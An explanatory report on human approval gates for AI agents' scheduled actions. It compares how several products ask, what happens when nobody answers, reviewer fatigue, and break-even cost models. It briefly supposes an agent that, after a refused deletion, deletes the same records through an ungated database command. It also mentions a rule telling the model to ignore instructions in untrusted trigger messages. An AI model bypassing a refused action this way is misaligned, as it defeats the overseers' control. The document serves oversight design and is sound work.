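# Human approval before scheduled or consequential AI agent actions

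## What an approval gate is, and what it takes for one to constrain an agent

An approval gate is a point in an AI agent's work where an action cannot run until a person approves it. An AI agent is a language model with access to other software, which lets it delete files, send email, spend money or release new code. Gates are a common safeguard. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) examined 21 agent systems in commercial or public use and found that 15 ask users to approve individual operations while the agent works.

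For example, a company wants to erase the records of customers who have bought nothing for seven years, so a manager tells an agent to clear old customer records every Friday night. The instruction leaves open questions such as whether a customer with an unpaid invoice counts as old, and whether "clear" means archive or erase.

### What happens on a Friday night

The model inside an agent produces text. To do anything else, it needs tools, which are functions that other software provides. Examples in the Model Context Protocol, an open standard for connecting models to tools, include querying a database and performing a computation. A tool call is the model's request to run one of these functions with particular inputs. On a typical Friday, the agent calls a search tool, gets back a list of about 400 records, and then calls a delete tool with that list.

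The gate belongs in the ordinary software between the agent's request and the function it calls. The Model Context Protocol standard recommends but does not require that a person always be able to deny a tool call. *Agent-First Tool API* (2026), a design for business systems, sets out the steps. When a call triggers the gate, the software saves the whole call, including the inputs and the records they refer to. It then sends a request to the approver and suspends that line of work, though the agent may continue with other tasks. If the approver says yes, the software resumes from the saved copy; if the approver says no, it returns a refusal with the approver's reason. The saved copy matters because if the agent repeated its search after the manager's approval, it could delete a different list from the one the manager saw.

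Not every call needs to reach a person. Huang and Zhou (2026), in *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns*, describe a common arrangement in which fixed rules block some actions and allow low-risk ones, and a person decides the rest. They sort actions by how much damage a mistake would do and whether anyone can undo it. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) similarly says the agent should stop for a person if the action is irreversible, costs more than a set budget, or has an estimated chance of success below a threshold.

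An irreversible action is one whose effects nobody can undo with reasonable effort or expense. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, lists permanent deletion, sending communications and making payments as examples. Whether an action is reversible depends as much on its surroundings as on its type. *DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) compares two ways an agent could tidy a downloads folder when given the same instruction. It could move a file to the Trash, where it stays recoverable for 30 days, or delete it permanently. Similarly, a company that keeps backups for 90 days can restore customer records deleted by mistake, provided somebody notices the loss within that time.

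An instruction to "check with me if you're unsure" is much weaker than a gate because it lets the model decide when to stop. Pochampally tested ten models on the same scenarios in two ways, first asking them to judge a proposed action and then giving them tools to carry out the task. Every model stopped to ask the user less often when it had the tools, and one model's rate fell from 47.5% to 4.2%. Three of the models also took a test with explicit written rules and followed them almost perfectly, so the problem seems to be ambiguous instructions, such as the Friday one.

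It is also a scheduled task, an instruction that a user saves once and an agent runs later or repeatedly, often with nobody present. The manager who wrote it in January is probably at home when the delete call comes up. The data can also change while the instruction stays the same. Suppose that in March the company buys a competitor and imports its customers, whose "last purchase" field is blank, and the search tool treats a blank as old. That Friday the agent proposes to delete 9,200 records, about 8,800 of which belong to active customers.

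### Four moments at which to ask

The company can ask the manager to approve each action before it runs. Every Friday, the manager gets a message showing the actual delete call and the number of records it would delete. Only this arrangement lets the manager see the March list before it is deleted. It interrupts the manager every week, and would do so far more often for an agent that makes dozens of consequential calls in an evening.

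Approval can instead cover a whole plan. The agent lays out its steps (search, set aside customers with open invoices, delete the rest) and the manager approves the sequence before any of it starts. For example, Google's *Reviewing plans & giving feedback* explains that Jules, a coding agent, presents a plan for the user to revise or approve before it writes code. Reviewing a plan helps the manager catch a misunderstanding, such as the agent intending to delete records the manager wanted archived. It is less useful for catching bad data. The March plan would read the same as the February one because the search has not yet run when the manager reads it.

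Approval can also come when somebody creates a rule or a schedule. When the manager approves the weekly job in January, that approval becomes a standing permission, which a person gives once and which covers later actions of the same kind. *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions*, from Amazon's cloud business AWS, explains that standing permissions move human judgment from the moment of action to the moment of the grant. The wording of the grant therefore has to set the limits that the manager would otherwise have applied on the night. AWS advises tying each grant to a specific command, pattern of inputs or resource, and warns that a grant with no such limits in effect removes oversight from a whole class of operations. For example, "Delete up to 500 records a week from the inactive list" would stop the March deletion even with nobody awake, whereas "Delete old customer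 records" would allow it.

Finally, the company can ask for approval when a permission comes up for renewal. This is re-authorization, a new human decision that a standing permission or scheduled task needs to continue. Many organizations already do this for their staff. Microsoft sells a service in which managers or group owners confirm, at intervals from weekly to annual, that people still need their access. AWS recommends something similar for an agent's riskier permissions. The interval can be as short as a single run. IMDA describes a data privacy company, Terminal 3, that uses an agent to run its monthly payroll. Before each cycle, the human resources director issues a new authorization that caps the total transfer.

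A quarterly renewal would come too late to save the customer records the agent deleted in March, though it might prevent a repeat. When the renewal is due, a list of the last thirteen runs, with one of them twenty times the usual size, gives the manager a basis for deciding, while a box reading "Continue weekly clean-up?" gives hardly any.

The manager might combine these arrangements by approving the plan in January, granting a permission capped at 500 records, getting a message only when a run exceeds the cap, and reviewing the whole job every quarter.

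### The silence rule

The silence rule determines what happens when no one responds to an approval request, which is the most likely outcome late on a Friday. The action may run, it may wait, or the software may cancel it. The same choice arises when a permission comes up for renewal. Under an auto-renew default the permission continues unless someone ends it, while under a lapse default it ends unless someone renews it.

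Suppose that the manager is on leave and sees neither the March request nor the renewal notice.

| If nobody answers | The March request to delete 9,200 records | The notice to renew the weekly job |
|---|---|---|
| Run | At the deadline the agent deletes the records, active customers included | The job continues, with the faulty search still in it (auto-renew) |
| Wait | The records stay, and the request is there when the manager returns, perhaps along with later ones | The job pauses until someone answers |
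| Cancel | The request fails, the records stay, and the agent may propose the same deletion next Friday | The job ends, and old records pile up until someone notices (lapse) |

All three rules are in use. One of the closest real parallels to the Friday task is a Microsoft records-management feature that emails a reviewer when a document's retention period ends and asks them to confirm its permanent deletion. Administrators can turn on automatic approval after 7 to 365 days (14 by default). If the reviewer does nothing at the final stage, the software approves the item for deletion, according to the product notice in Handsontek's *Microsoft Purview compliance portal* (2023). Jules also approves its own plan on a timer if the user navigates away. In Anthropic's desktop app for its Claude models, a scheduled task stalls at a permission prompt until someone answers it. On the code-hosting service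 GitHub, a job that needs a reviewer's approval fails if nobody approves it within 30 days.

An arrangement that lets an action run when nobody responds is not strictly an approval gate. It gives people notice and time to object, which can be sensible for a reversible action. Published guidance leans against this for irreversible actions. AWS says the fallback should typically block the operation, and IMDA suggests denying actions by default when human supervisors are unreachable.

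Blocking an action can also cause harm. If the law requires the company to erase old records by a certain date, cancelling the deletion would be a breach. In Microsoft's access reviews, the administrator chooses whether an unanswered review leaves access as it is, approves it, removes it or follows the system's recommendation. The first two have much the same effect on the person whose access is under review, and the last leaves the decision to software.

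### How reviewers fail, and how to measure it

Approval fatigue is the decline in a person's attention as they answer many approval requests. Habituation is the narrower effect of responding less to one repeated, familiar signal. For example, a manager barely notices the fortieth Friday message, even when rested and with no other requests answered that day. Rubber-stamping is approving something without examining it, for any reason, such as tiredness or having received too little information to examine.

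Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's proposal instead of checking it oneself. IMDA, as quoted by Computer Weekly, links it to over-trust in a system "that has performed reliably in the past". This is a problem for scheduled tasks because forty weekly runs without incident give reviewers fair reason to trust the agent, but also lead them to stop checking its proposals closely.

Two rates describe a reviewer's performance. The catch rate is the share of harmful or unauthorized proposals that the reviewer stops, and the false-stop rate is the share of acceptable proposals that the reviewer stops. Neither means much alone, since a manager who refuses everything has a perfect catch rate but makes the agent useless. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), which studies models in the reviewer's role, uses the same two measures under their names from signal detection theory, "hits" and "false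 alarms". The theory uses them to measure separately how well a reviewer tells bad proposals from good ones and how readily the reviewer refuses. A warning that makes the manager more suspicious of every proposal will raise both rates without improving the manager's ability to spot bad ones.

The base rate is the share of proposals that are harmful or unauthorized. It depends on the agent and its task, and the reviewer has no control over it.

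### When a gate constrains

An approval gate constrains an agent only if the agent would otherwise take some unwanted actions, the reviewer can tell which ones to stop, and refused actions stay blocked. If any of these conditions is missing, the gate may still record who approved what, but it does not change what the agent does.

It is easy to overlook the requirement that something would otherwise have run. If the agent's database account can reach only archived copies, active customers' records are safe whether or not the manager reads the Friday message. The same is true if the agent never proposes a bad deletion. In both cases, the gate may look successful because no harm was recorded, even though it prevented nothing.

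Whether the reviewer can tell depends on both the request and the person. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) breaks the problem into steps: the relevant cues must be available in time, and the overseer must detect them and interpret them correctly. "Delete 9,200 records?" contains a cue only for a manager who remembers that the usual figure is about 400. Ten sample names with their latest orders would make the error plain to almost anyone. A full database log would contain the same information but make it harder to find, which is presumably why IMDA asks for short requests that make the risk clear.

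A refusal holds if the refused outcome does not happen anyway. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) uses the term "pseudo-options" for controls that only seem to influence a system, such as a stop button that does not work. With agents, a refusal can fail in subtler ways. The manager refuses the delete call, and the agent, still trying to finish its task, deletes the same records with a direct database command that no gate covers. Or the schedule repeats the request every Friday until a colleague covering for the manager approves it.

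Sterz and colleagues require four things of an effective overseer: causal power over the system or its effects, enough knowledge of the situation, self-control, and fitting intentions. Causal power corresponds closely to the requirement that a refusal stops the action, and knowledge to the requirement that the approver can tell when to refuse. Self-control includes the ability to stay attentive, which they say can fail when oversight work is so dull that a normal person's mind inevitably wanders. All four requirements concern the overseer, and even an ideal overseer doesn't determine whether there is anything to stop, which depends on the agent and its other safeguards.

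### Why a high approval rate is not enough

People who doubt that gates work often point to how rarely anyone refuses. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports, for example, that users of its coding agent approve 97% of permission prompts. That figure is compatible with very good reviewing and with almost none. If b is the base rate, c the catch rate and f the false-stop rate, then

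approval rate = 1 − [b × c + (1 − b) × f]

If 20 of 1,000 requests are harmful, a careful reviewer might stop all 20, mistakenly stop 10 good ones, and approve the other 970. An inattentive reviewer who refuses 3% of requests at random would have the same 97% approval rate, but would stop fewer than one of the harmful requests on average. Anthropic interprets its own figure as a sign of reflexive clicking, though it grants that most of the prompts probably concern safe, routine commands.

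IMDA recommends tracking how often people reject or modify an agent's actions, and says that a low rate "may signal" rubber-stamping. A careful reviewer can also have a low rate if few of the requests are bad. Telling the two apart requires independent knowledge of which requests were bad, either from a later audit or from planting requests known to be harmful and counting how many the reviewer approves.

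A low approval rate is no more reassuring. If one request in 1,000 is harmful, a reviewer who catches 90% of harmful requests and wrongly stops 5% of good ones will block about 55 good actions for every harmful one. People who work with that gate will probably, and reasonably, want to loosen it. If one of the Friday task's 52 requests in a year is bad, a manager who makes no mistakes approves 98% of them, compared with 100% for one who approves without reading.

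## How current products handle approval for scheduled and recurring work

Most public evidence on how products handle approval when nobody is watching comes from help pages, release notes and security guides. These documents describe how the software is meant to behave, including where it stops, who can answer a request, and what happens if nobody does. They don't show how many people click an "always allow" button or how long a typical request waits. They also go out of date quickly. By September 2026 OpenAI had withdrawn one of the agents described below, and at the end of that month it launched another.

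### Claude Code's cloud tasks

Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, has three schedulers. One runs jobs on a server, one on the user's computer, and one inside an open session.

A cloud task is a saved instruction and the code repositories and outside services it may use. It can start on a schedule (at most once an hour), when another program calls it, or when something happens on GitHub, such as a colleague proposing a code change. It runs even when the user's laptop is closed.

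When an Anthropic cloud task reaches its scheduled time, the software makes a fresh copy of the repositories, opens a new session and gives Claude the saved instruction. The user does not choose how strict the task's permission checks are. According to Anthropic, each new run starts in auto mode, in which a second model allows or blocks actions that would otherwise wait for a person. One blocked action does not end the run. A person is needed only in certain cases, such as when an action matches an "ask" rule or the number of blocks passes a threshold. A prompt then appears in that run's session and waits until someone opens the run and answers. If auto mode is unavailable, perhaps because the organization has turned it off, the run keeps the permission mode it launched in.

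In October 2026, the comparison table in Anthropic's *Run prompts on a schedule* said that cloud tasks ran autonomously, with no permission prompts. The November documentation describes the stops above and drops the product's earlier name, "routines". Anthropic does not explain whether it changed the software or only the description. If the November description is right, an unanswered prompt can delay a job that someone is relying on to finish overnight.

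Anthropic also separates assigning Claude a task from consenting to the actions it involves. Claude carries out the saved instruction as its assignment. But the timer going off shows only that an authorized session on the account saved the text earlier. Because the text is not live user input, it "can't act as approval or consent" for actions during the run. If the manager from the earlier example wrote "delete old customer records, and I approve the deletion", the second half would not count as an answer to a permission prompt in March.

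In auto mode, few actions need a person's consent, so this is less strict than it sounds. The user makes more important decisions at setup, when choosing which repositories, network addresses and outside services the task can reach. Anthropic includes all of the account's connected services by default, and Claude can both read from and write to them. A user who clicks "Create" without removing any may give a weekly cleanup job access to the team's chat and issue tracker, where anything it does appears under the user's name.

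A program that starts a cloud task can include a message, such as the details of an alert. The software labels that message as untrusted and tells Claude not to follow instructions in it unless the task's saved instruction says to. Anyone with the task's access token could send such a message, so whoever writes the saved instruction decides in advance how much an outsider's text can influence the run.

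How a run started can also affect whether Claude asks. In a mode called "Accept edits", Claude can publish a new private web page without asking if the timetable started the run, but must ask if an outside program or a GitHub event did. It must also ask before updating a page that is public, or one whose viewers would automatically see the new version. (In auto mode, the second model makes most of these decisions.)

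A recurring cloud task has no expiry date. It turns off if its GitHub connection has been missing for 72 hours, and the user then has to reconnect and turn it back on. This resembles re-authorization, but a lost connection triggers it, not doubts about the task. A task that stays connected could run for years without anyone looking at it again.

Reviewing the job again may also take more work than it seems. Anthropic marks a run as succeeded if the session ended without the software reporting a failure. Blocked requests and unfinished work appear only in the run's transcript, so a manager who scanned thirteen rows with no errors each quarter would learn little about what the agent had done. Cloud tasks also belong to one person's account and are not shared with teammates, so a colleague covering for the manager apparently cannot answer a waiting prompt.

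### Desktop tasks and the trial run

Desktop tasks run on the user's own computer, and only while the app is open and the machine is awake. The user sets a permission mode for each task, which affects how often a run stalls at a permission prompt.

To avoid these stalls, Anthropic recommends a trial run. The user starts the new task by hand with the "Run now" button and answers every permission prompt that comes up with "always allow". Later runs skip most of those prompts. The approvals appear in a panel on the task's page, where the user can revoke them.

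The trial run lets the user see the actual tool calls, which is an advantage over approving a task in the abstract, but it samples only one day. Suppose the manager did the trial in January, when the agent proposed to delete about 400 records, and clicked "always allow" on the delete tool. The March request to delete 9,200 would probably go through without a prompt, because the approval covers the tool regardless of how many records it deletes. The procedure also gives the user a reason to click "always allow" whether or not the action is safe, because the task will otherwise get stuck.

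Some approvals can't be saved for later runs. Developers can mark a tool as requiring a person. It then prompts on every call, with no "always allow" option, so a scheduled run that uses it stalls every time. A task can change its own schedule or instruction only if the user starts the run by hand and approves the change each time. Permission to edit a file lasts only for the session in which the user gave it, and Anthropic suggests changing the task's permission mode instead.

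Users can change a task's instructions without going through this approval process. The instructions are stored in a text file on the computer, and edits take effect at the next run. Anthropic doesn't mention resetting saved approvals when the wording changes, so a user could approve the delete tool for one job and, months later, rewrite the instructions to use it for something else.

### Loops that delete themselves

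The third scheduler, a command called `/loop`, repeats an instruction inside an open session. A programmer might use it to check every five minutes whether a release has finished. If the user gives no interval, Claude ends each round by picking a wait of between a minute and an hour, depending on what it found. The loop inherits the session's permission settings.

A recurring loop expires seven days after the user creates it. It runs one last time and then deletes itself, which Anthropic says limits how long a forgotten loop can run. To keep the job running longer, the user must cancel and recreate the loop before it expires, or move the job to a cloud or desktop task.

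This is the clearest lapse default in any of these products, but it has two limits. First, the week runs from the loop's creation, regardless of how much the loop has done or whether anyone has checked on it, so a loop that runs every five minutes could run about 2,000 times before it expires. Second, Anthropic applies the rule to the scheduler that is easiest to notice, since closing the session normally stops a loop anyway. Its two more durable schedulers have no equivalent rule, although a forgotten job could do more damage there.

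Loops also treat past consent differently from cloud tasks. A user who types `/loop` with no instruction gets a built-in maintenance routine, which continues unfinished work and looks after open code changes. In this routine, Claude pushes code or deletes things only if doing so continues something the conversation has already authorized. What the user said earlier can therefore count as permission, perhaps because it is in the same conversation and Claude can see what it referred to. But this limit is part of an instruction to the model, so it is weaker than a gate.

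### OpenAI's agents

OpenAI's agents have had different approval rules. The oldest covered here, ChatGPT agent, could browse websites, fill in forms and edit spreadsheets. In *Introducing ChatGPT agent*, OpenAI promised that it would request permission before "actions of consequence". Users could set a finished task to repeat daily, weekly or monthly, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent*, the help page from when the product was live. The agent asked for confirmation before high-impact actions, handed control to the user at logins, and required the user to watch on certain websites. OpenAI did not explain how these safeguards worked when a task repeated with no user present. A later version of *ChatGPT agent* says the product is no longer available and directs users to ChatGPT Work.

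OpenAI's release notes for business customers, *ChatGPT Business catatan rilis*, date the arrival of ChatGPT Work to July 9, 2026. It handles longer jobs across connected apps, and users approve important actions as it goes. It can also run scheduled tasks. According to OpenAI's *Scheduled tasks in ChatGPT*, sending a message or changing data outside ChatGPT may require approval, and the task then pauses until the user reviews it. Anthropic describes a waiting prompt in Claude Code as holding up one run, while OpenAI describes the task itself as paused, so later runs presumably wait too.

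Whether a task reaches that point depends on separate settings. OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* lists four levels:

- Always ask, even before reading from an app.
- Read freely, but ask before making changes.
- Approve low-risk actions automatically. Riskier ones may need confirmation, or the software may deny them.
- Allow all supported actions without asking.

The last level is missing from the standard account-wide setting but may be available for an individual app. An approval request can also include an "Always allow" button. OpenAI offers this button for personal accounts that the user has explicitly connected, but not to members of managed workspaces or for actions that need extra safety review. OpenAI gives no end date for an approval saved this way.

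A scheduled task does not need an end date. OpenAI's example of a recurring reminder has its end date set to "Never end". Inactive tasks "may pause automatically", which is a mild form of lapsing by default, but OpenAI does not define "inactive". Some tasks respond to events such as a new email. Together, a user's event-triggered tasks can run up to 30 times an hour and 720 times a day, so one decision at setup may cover hundreds of runs within a day. Connecting a bank account to ChatGPT's finance feature may create a weekly update task without a separate decision by the user. A summary of the user's own spending is low-risk, but the task continues by default until the user pauses or deletes it, and it requires no separate approval at the start.

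The rules for sharing a task are stricter. The recipient gets a copy of the instruction and schedule, but not the sender's app connections. The recipient has to schedule the copy using their own account and permissions, so the sender's approval does not carry over.

#### Workspace agents

An employee can build a workspace agent that a whole team uses in ChatGPT or Slack, sometimes on a schedule, so the builder's approval settings can affect the whole team. OpenAI's *Workspace agents security overview* (2026) states that actions that change data require human approval by default, but the builder can change this. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Workspace Agents for Enterprise and Business* calls the default "Always ask" and explains that, for some apps, the builder can choose "Never ask" or set different rules for particular actions. OpenAI's *Introducing workspace agents in ChatGPT* lists sending an email,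 editing a spreadsheet and adding a calendar event as typical candidates for approval.

Once a builder chooses "Never ask", the people who later use the agent may never see an approval prompt for those actions. In Slack, agents generally work through a shared account or one that the builder set up, because Slack cannot pause a run for each user to log in. The agent may therefore act with access that the person asking does not have.

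Builders and administrators can control which inputs an action accepts, as well as whether it runs. Input limits are the closest these products come to the earlier grant of "up to 500 records a week", at least if the relevant limit is one of the action's inputs. The security overview gives no rule for what happens when a scheduled run reaches an approval request and nobody responds. OpenAI instead advises administrators to decide what they expect for review, approval and rollback before they roll out agents that can write to other systems.

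#### Dots

On September 29, 2026, OpenAI announced dots, agents that stay on between conversations, each with its own computer and browser in the cloud. Keverenge (2026) reported in *OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent that never* that dots can connect to more than 4,000 apps, keep working after the user leaves, and ask for approval before sensitive actions. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes*, the user gives the dot a goal, connects the apps it needs, and defines what it can do on its own.

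That setup makes the usual choice between approving a schedule and approving each run harder to apply, because a dot has no fixed list of runs and its next step depends on how the work is going. The user in effect approves a goal and a boundary, so the approval's effectiveness depends on how well the boundary covers what the dot will try. OpenAI's launch note gives no rule for what happens when the user doesn't respond, but the company's help index, *ChatGPT*, lists a separate FAQ on when a dot needs approval.

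Dots were at first available mainly to subscribers on expensive plans. On December 2, Ortiz (2026) reported in *Dots opens up* that OpenAI was extending them to the cheaper Plus plan. American Plus users also gained Wallet, which completes purchases inside ChatGPT with the user's approval.

### When things change between approval and action

When users approve an action in advance, they have to assume what conditions will be like when it runs. In Claude Code's desktop app, even the time of a scheduled task can change. If the computer was asleep at the scheduled time, the app checks for runs missed in the last seven days when the computer wakes, then starts one catch-up run for the most recent and discards the rest. A task set for 9 a.m. could therefore run at 11 p.m. The delay is harmless if the task summarizes code changes, but it could cause problems if the task emails clients to remind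 them of a meeting that morning.

Anthropic warns about this and suggests writing limits into the instruction, such as telling Claude to skip the review if it is after 5 p.m. That helps, but it leaves the model to enforce the limit. A deadline in the scheduler would be firmer, because the software would refuse to start a run after that time.

What a scheduled task works with can also change after someone approves it. By default, a desktop task works on whatever files are in its folder when it runs, including half-finished edits. A cloud task copies the latest version of the code at each run. Users usually want this, but it means the January approval applies to code written since then. Websites and tools change too, and *Approvals, security, and privacy*, the guide to xAI's Grok Bot agent, gives this as a reason to avoid broad rules such as allowing everything in the browser. xAI also advises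 users to pause a routine when the system it draws on changes. This advice is sensible but hard to follow, because someone has to connect the change to the routine. The manager in the Friday example would have had to hear about the purchase of a competitor and remember a clean-up job saved two months earlier.

Asking at the moment of action avoids most of this, but if the prompt can wait indefinitely, the approver may answer late and rely on old information. For example, the deletion request might wait for two weeks while the manager is on leave. The saved copy keeps the list from changing, but a customer on it may have placed an order in the meantime.

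xAI handles this with a time limit. If the user is in the conversation, Grok Bot's request waits for an answer. If the work started without the user, from a routine or a trigger, the request expires after about ten minutes and the action does not run. To finish the job, the user has to ask the agent to try again. The short limit makes it unlikely that anybody approves a stale request, at the price of blocking nearly everything that needs approval overnight.

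### How stalled work pushes people toward standing permissions

Approval prompts work poorly for unattended jobs. People schedule a job overnight so they don't have to be there, but if it stops for approval at 2 a.m., they wake up to find the work undone. To avoid this, they can either get up to answer the prompt or grant standing permission in advance. Almost everyone will prefer standing permission, and the products make it easy to grant.

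Anthropic's documentation tells users to click "always allow" during a trial run to keep a desktop task from stalling later. Grok Bot may offer a similar choice when an approval request expires. The notice can include a button reading "Always allow this in the future", which adds a rule for later actions without running the expired one. Users see this button just after learning that the agent did not do its job, which is a poor time for careful thought. However, they can also see a specific action and its inputs, which someone writing a rule in advance cannot. The documents do not show which effect is larger, and xAI does not publish how often people click the button.

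Claude Code skips a scheduled desktop run if the previous one is still in progress, and a run waiting at an approval prompt probably counts as in progress. If so, a prompt left unanswered on Monday could block a daily task for the rest of the week, which strengthens the case for setting up scheduled tasks to run without approval prompts.

Companies have tried several ways to relieve the pressure without granting permanent permission. One is to limit how long a standing permission lasts. In Work, an agent sold by the French company Mistral AI, "Always allow" covers one function for the current session only, according to the company's *Safety and approvals*, so a hasty approval expires when the session ends. This suits a person sitting at a screen better than a weekly job, which would need approval again every week.

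RunAgents, a platform for companies that run their own agents, offers more choice. According to its *Release Notes* (2026), a team can approve one action, one run or a short window of work. Agents can read from outside systems freely, but changes need approval. A run pauses when it reaches a change that needs approval and resumes automatically once approved. Approving a single run seems especially useful for scheduled work. A manager could approve Friday's clean-up that afternoon, covering its twenty deletions with one decision, and next week's run would need a new approval. This is close to the payroll arrangement described earlier. However, someone still has to approve the run every week, which gives up part of the convenience of scheduling.

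Another approach is to have a model answer most approval prompts instead of the user, as Claude Code does in its cloud tasks. OpenAI does something similar in its coding agent, Codex. OpenAI says that when the reviewing model rejects an action, it gives the agent a reason, so the agent can look for a safer route without stopping for the user. This keeps work moving overnight, but the user's standing permission then lets another model decide which actions to allow.

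### What surveys of designs add

Wang, Li and Tian surveyed 59 research papers and the 21 agent systems mentioned earlier. Michael and Roesner surveyed 21 proposed designs and five commercial agents.

Surveys like these can establish that asking before an action is a common design. Like the product documents, though, they are limited to what designers offer. An agent can count as one that asks even if it has a setting that turns the question off. For scheduled work, the details of each design matter more than the count, and products differ a good deal in those details.

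| Product | When it asks a person | What silence does | Whether permission expires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, cloud task | Seldom: a model decides most cases, but "ask" rules and repeated blocks bring in a person | The run waits | No set date; the task turns off after 72 hours without its GitHub connection |
| Claude Code, desktop task | Depends on the task's permission mode; some tools ask on every call | The run stalls | "Always allow" has no set end for most tools, but the user can revoke it |
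| Claude Code, `/loop` | Follows the open session's settings | Follows the open session's settings | A recurring loop deletes itself after seven days |
| ChatGPT, scheduled task | May ask before sending messages or changing outside data, depending on app permissions | The task pauses | No set date for a saved approval; inactive tasks may pause |
| ChatGPT agent (withdrawn) | Before high-impact actions, and at logins | No stated rule for scheduled runs | No stated end for repeat runs |
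| OpenAI workspace agents | Before changing data, unless the builder has altered the default | No rule in the security overview | No rule in the security overview |
| OpenAI dots | Before sensitive actions, within limits the user defines | No rule in the launch note | No rule in the launch note |
| Grok Bot | When an "Ask first" rule matches or its automated review stops an action | Requests from unattended work expire after about ten minutes, and the action does not run | "Always allow" saves a rule with no stated end |
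| RunAgents | Before actions the team has put behind a gate | The run pauses | Depends on the approval: one action, one run or a short window |

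## What theory says about when to ask and when to let permission lapse

Products differ in when they ask for approval and whether a saved approval ever ends. Two small models help show what those choices cost. The first covers a single approval gate, and the second covers a standing permission that its owner no longer wants. The dollar amounts and most of the rates are illustrative.

### The break-even loss for one prompt

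Suppose an agent proposes an action that has a chance p of being bad, and a bad action causes a loss L. If the action runs without review, the expected loss is p × L.

Asking a person first replaces that loss with three smaller ones. The prompt itself costs c in time and interruption. (In the earlier formula for the approval rate, c stood for the catch rate, which is h here.) The reviewer misses some bad actions, which costs p × (1 − h) × L. The reviewer also stops some good ones, which costs (1 − p) × f × d, where f is the false-stop rate and d is the cost of one wrongly stopped action. Asking therefore pays if

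p × h × L > c + (1 − p) × f × d

Suppose one proposal in 1,000 is bad. Each prompt takes 15 seconds of a reviewer's time at $60 an hour, so c is $0.25. The reviewer wrongly stops 3% of good proposals, at a cost of $1 each. The right-hand side is then about $0.28, and dividing it by p × h gives the smallest loss that makes the prompt worthwhile.

| Catch rate | Break-even loss |
|---|---|
| 90% | about $310 |
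| 13.6% | about $2,060 |
| 5% | about $5,600 |

The two low catch rates come from an experiment on people approving an agent's actions. With reviewers like those, it still makes sense to ask about deleting 8,800 active customers, but not about an edit that somebody could undo in five minutes.

A prompt can pay for itself and still give little protection. If 1 action in 1,000 would cause a $100,000 loss and the reviewer catches 5% of these bad actions, each prompt costs 28 cents and saves $5 on average. That leaves $95 of the $100 expected loss per action. A backup or a cap on the number of records an action can affect would probably reduce the loss far more, because neither relies on the reviewer.

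The break-even loss also depends on how good the agent is. If the agent improves until only one proposal in 10,000 is bad, the break-even loss at a 90% catch rate rises from about $310 to about $3,100. Better agents therefore need to ask for approval less often, unless people also trust them with bigger decisions.

The formula compares asking with letting the action run, but software can also refuse. *CATWAY* (2026), a method for robots that take spoken or written commands, sets thresholds among the three options based on the penalty for each mistake. In its example, the penalty is 20 for executing an unsafe command, 1 for asking about a command that was fine, and 4 for refusing a command that was fine. If every command is either fine or unsafe, these penalties imply that the robot should execute when the chance that the command is unsafe is below about 5%, ask when it is between 5% and 60%,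 and refuse above that.

These thresholds depend strongly on the penalty for asking. *When Should a Failing Robot Ask?* (2026) models a robot that has failed at a task and can either act on its own diagnosis or ask a person, whose answer is correct 80% of the time. When the penalty is 1 unit, the robot should ask unless its diagnosis is at least 82% likely to be right. The threshold falls to 59% at 3 units and 24% at 6 units, and at 10 units the robot should never ask.

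Someone has to estimate p, and the agent may be a poor choice. Pochampally found that models ask less often when acting than when judging, and that a model can score well against human labels while ignoring what changed between two scenarios. That kind of change made the March deletion dangerous.

The model also treats h, f and c as independent, but redesigning a prompt will usually change all three. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) compared a conventional prompt with one that spelled out consequences. With the second prompt, catch rates rose from 45% to 76%, false stops from 8% to 14%, and median decision time from 16 to 33 seconds. If c rises in proportion to decision time, the formula favors the more informative prompt only when a bad action would cost more than about $1,000. Below that, the extra reading time and false stops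 outweigh the extra catches.

Finally, the formula assumes one decision per bad action, but an agent may propose the same bad deletion every Friday. If the reviews are independent, a reviewer with a 90% catch rate has a 65% chance of approving the deletion at least once in ten weeks. A reviewer who remembers the first refusal will do better.

### When more prompts mean fewer catches

So far the catch rate has not depended on how many prompts the reviewer gets. Suppose instead that it starts at 100% and falls by half a percentage point for every prompt in the day. One proposal in 1,000 is still bad, and each bad action costs $5,000.

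| Prompts a day | Catch rate | Expected harm stopped a day |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 75% | $187.50 |
| 100 | 50% | $250.00 |
| 150 | 25% | $187.50 |

Reviewing 150 prompts stops no more harm than reviewing 50 and takes at least as much time, probably far more. The problem is hard to see when considering one prompt at a time. At 100 prompts a day, one more prompt costs 28 cents and should stop $2.50 of harm, but it also lowers the catch rate on the other 100 by half a percentage point, which lets through $2.50 of harm. The company therefore spends 28 cents without reducing total harm.

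*The security cost of cheap user interaction* describes this problem for security software in general. Every unnecessary interruption leaves a person with less attention for everything else that needs it. Whoever adds the interruption has little reason to care, because a team that adds a prompt to its own tool gets credit for being careful, while the lost attention affects something else.

This is why removing safe prompts can help in two ways. Suppose 100 of the 150 daily prompts are for actions that never do harm, such as listing the files in a folder. If the software stops asking about them, the company saves about $28 a day in reviewing time and false stops. With only 50 prompts left, the reviewer catches 75% of bad actions instead of 25%. The break-even loss falls from about $1,120 to about $370 because each remaining prompt is three times as likely to be for a bad action, and then to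 about $125 because the reviewer is more alert.

The sorting does not have to be perfect when the fatigue curve is this steep. The 100 removed prompts could be just as dangerous as the 50 that remain, and the reviewer would still stop as much harm as before. With a flatter curve, sorting mistakes would matter much more.

In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan (2026) ran a more detailed version of this calculation. A language model scored 125 coding-agent actions for risk, and a simulated reviewer saw those above a threshold. The reviewer caught every dangerous action up to a set capacity, then lost two percentage points of reliability per extra review, down to a floor of 20%. With a capacity of 25 reviews, the best policy sent 64% of actions to the reviewer and let 42% of the dangerous ones through, compared with 57% when every action was sent. With a capacity of 50, the best policy sent 72%.

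Turan states that the fatigue curve is an assumption, so the result shows what follows if people tire in roughly this way. The 64% and 72% figures are also poor targets for an ordinary agent, because Turan deliberately chose hard cases and two-thirds of the actions were dangerous by the paper's labels. If one in 1,000 were dangerous, the best share to review would probably be much smaller.

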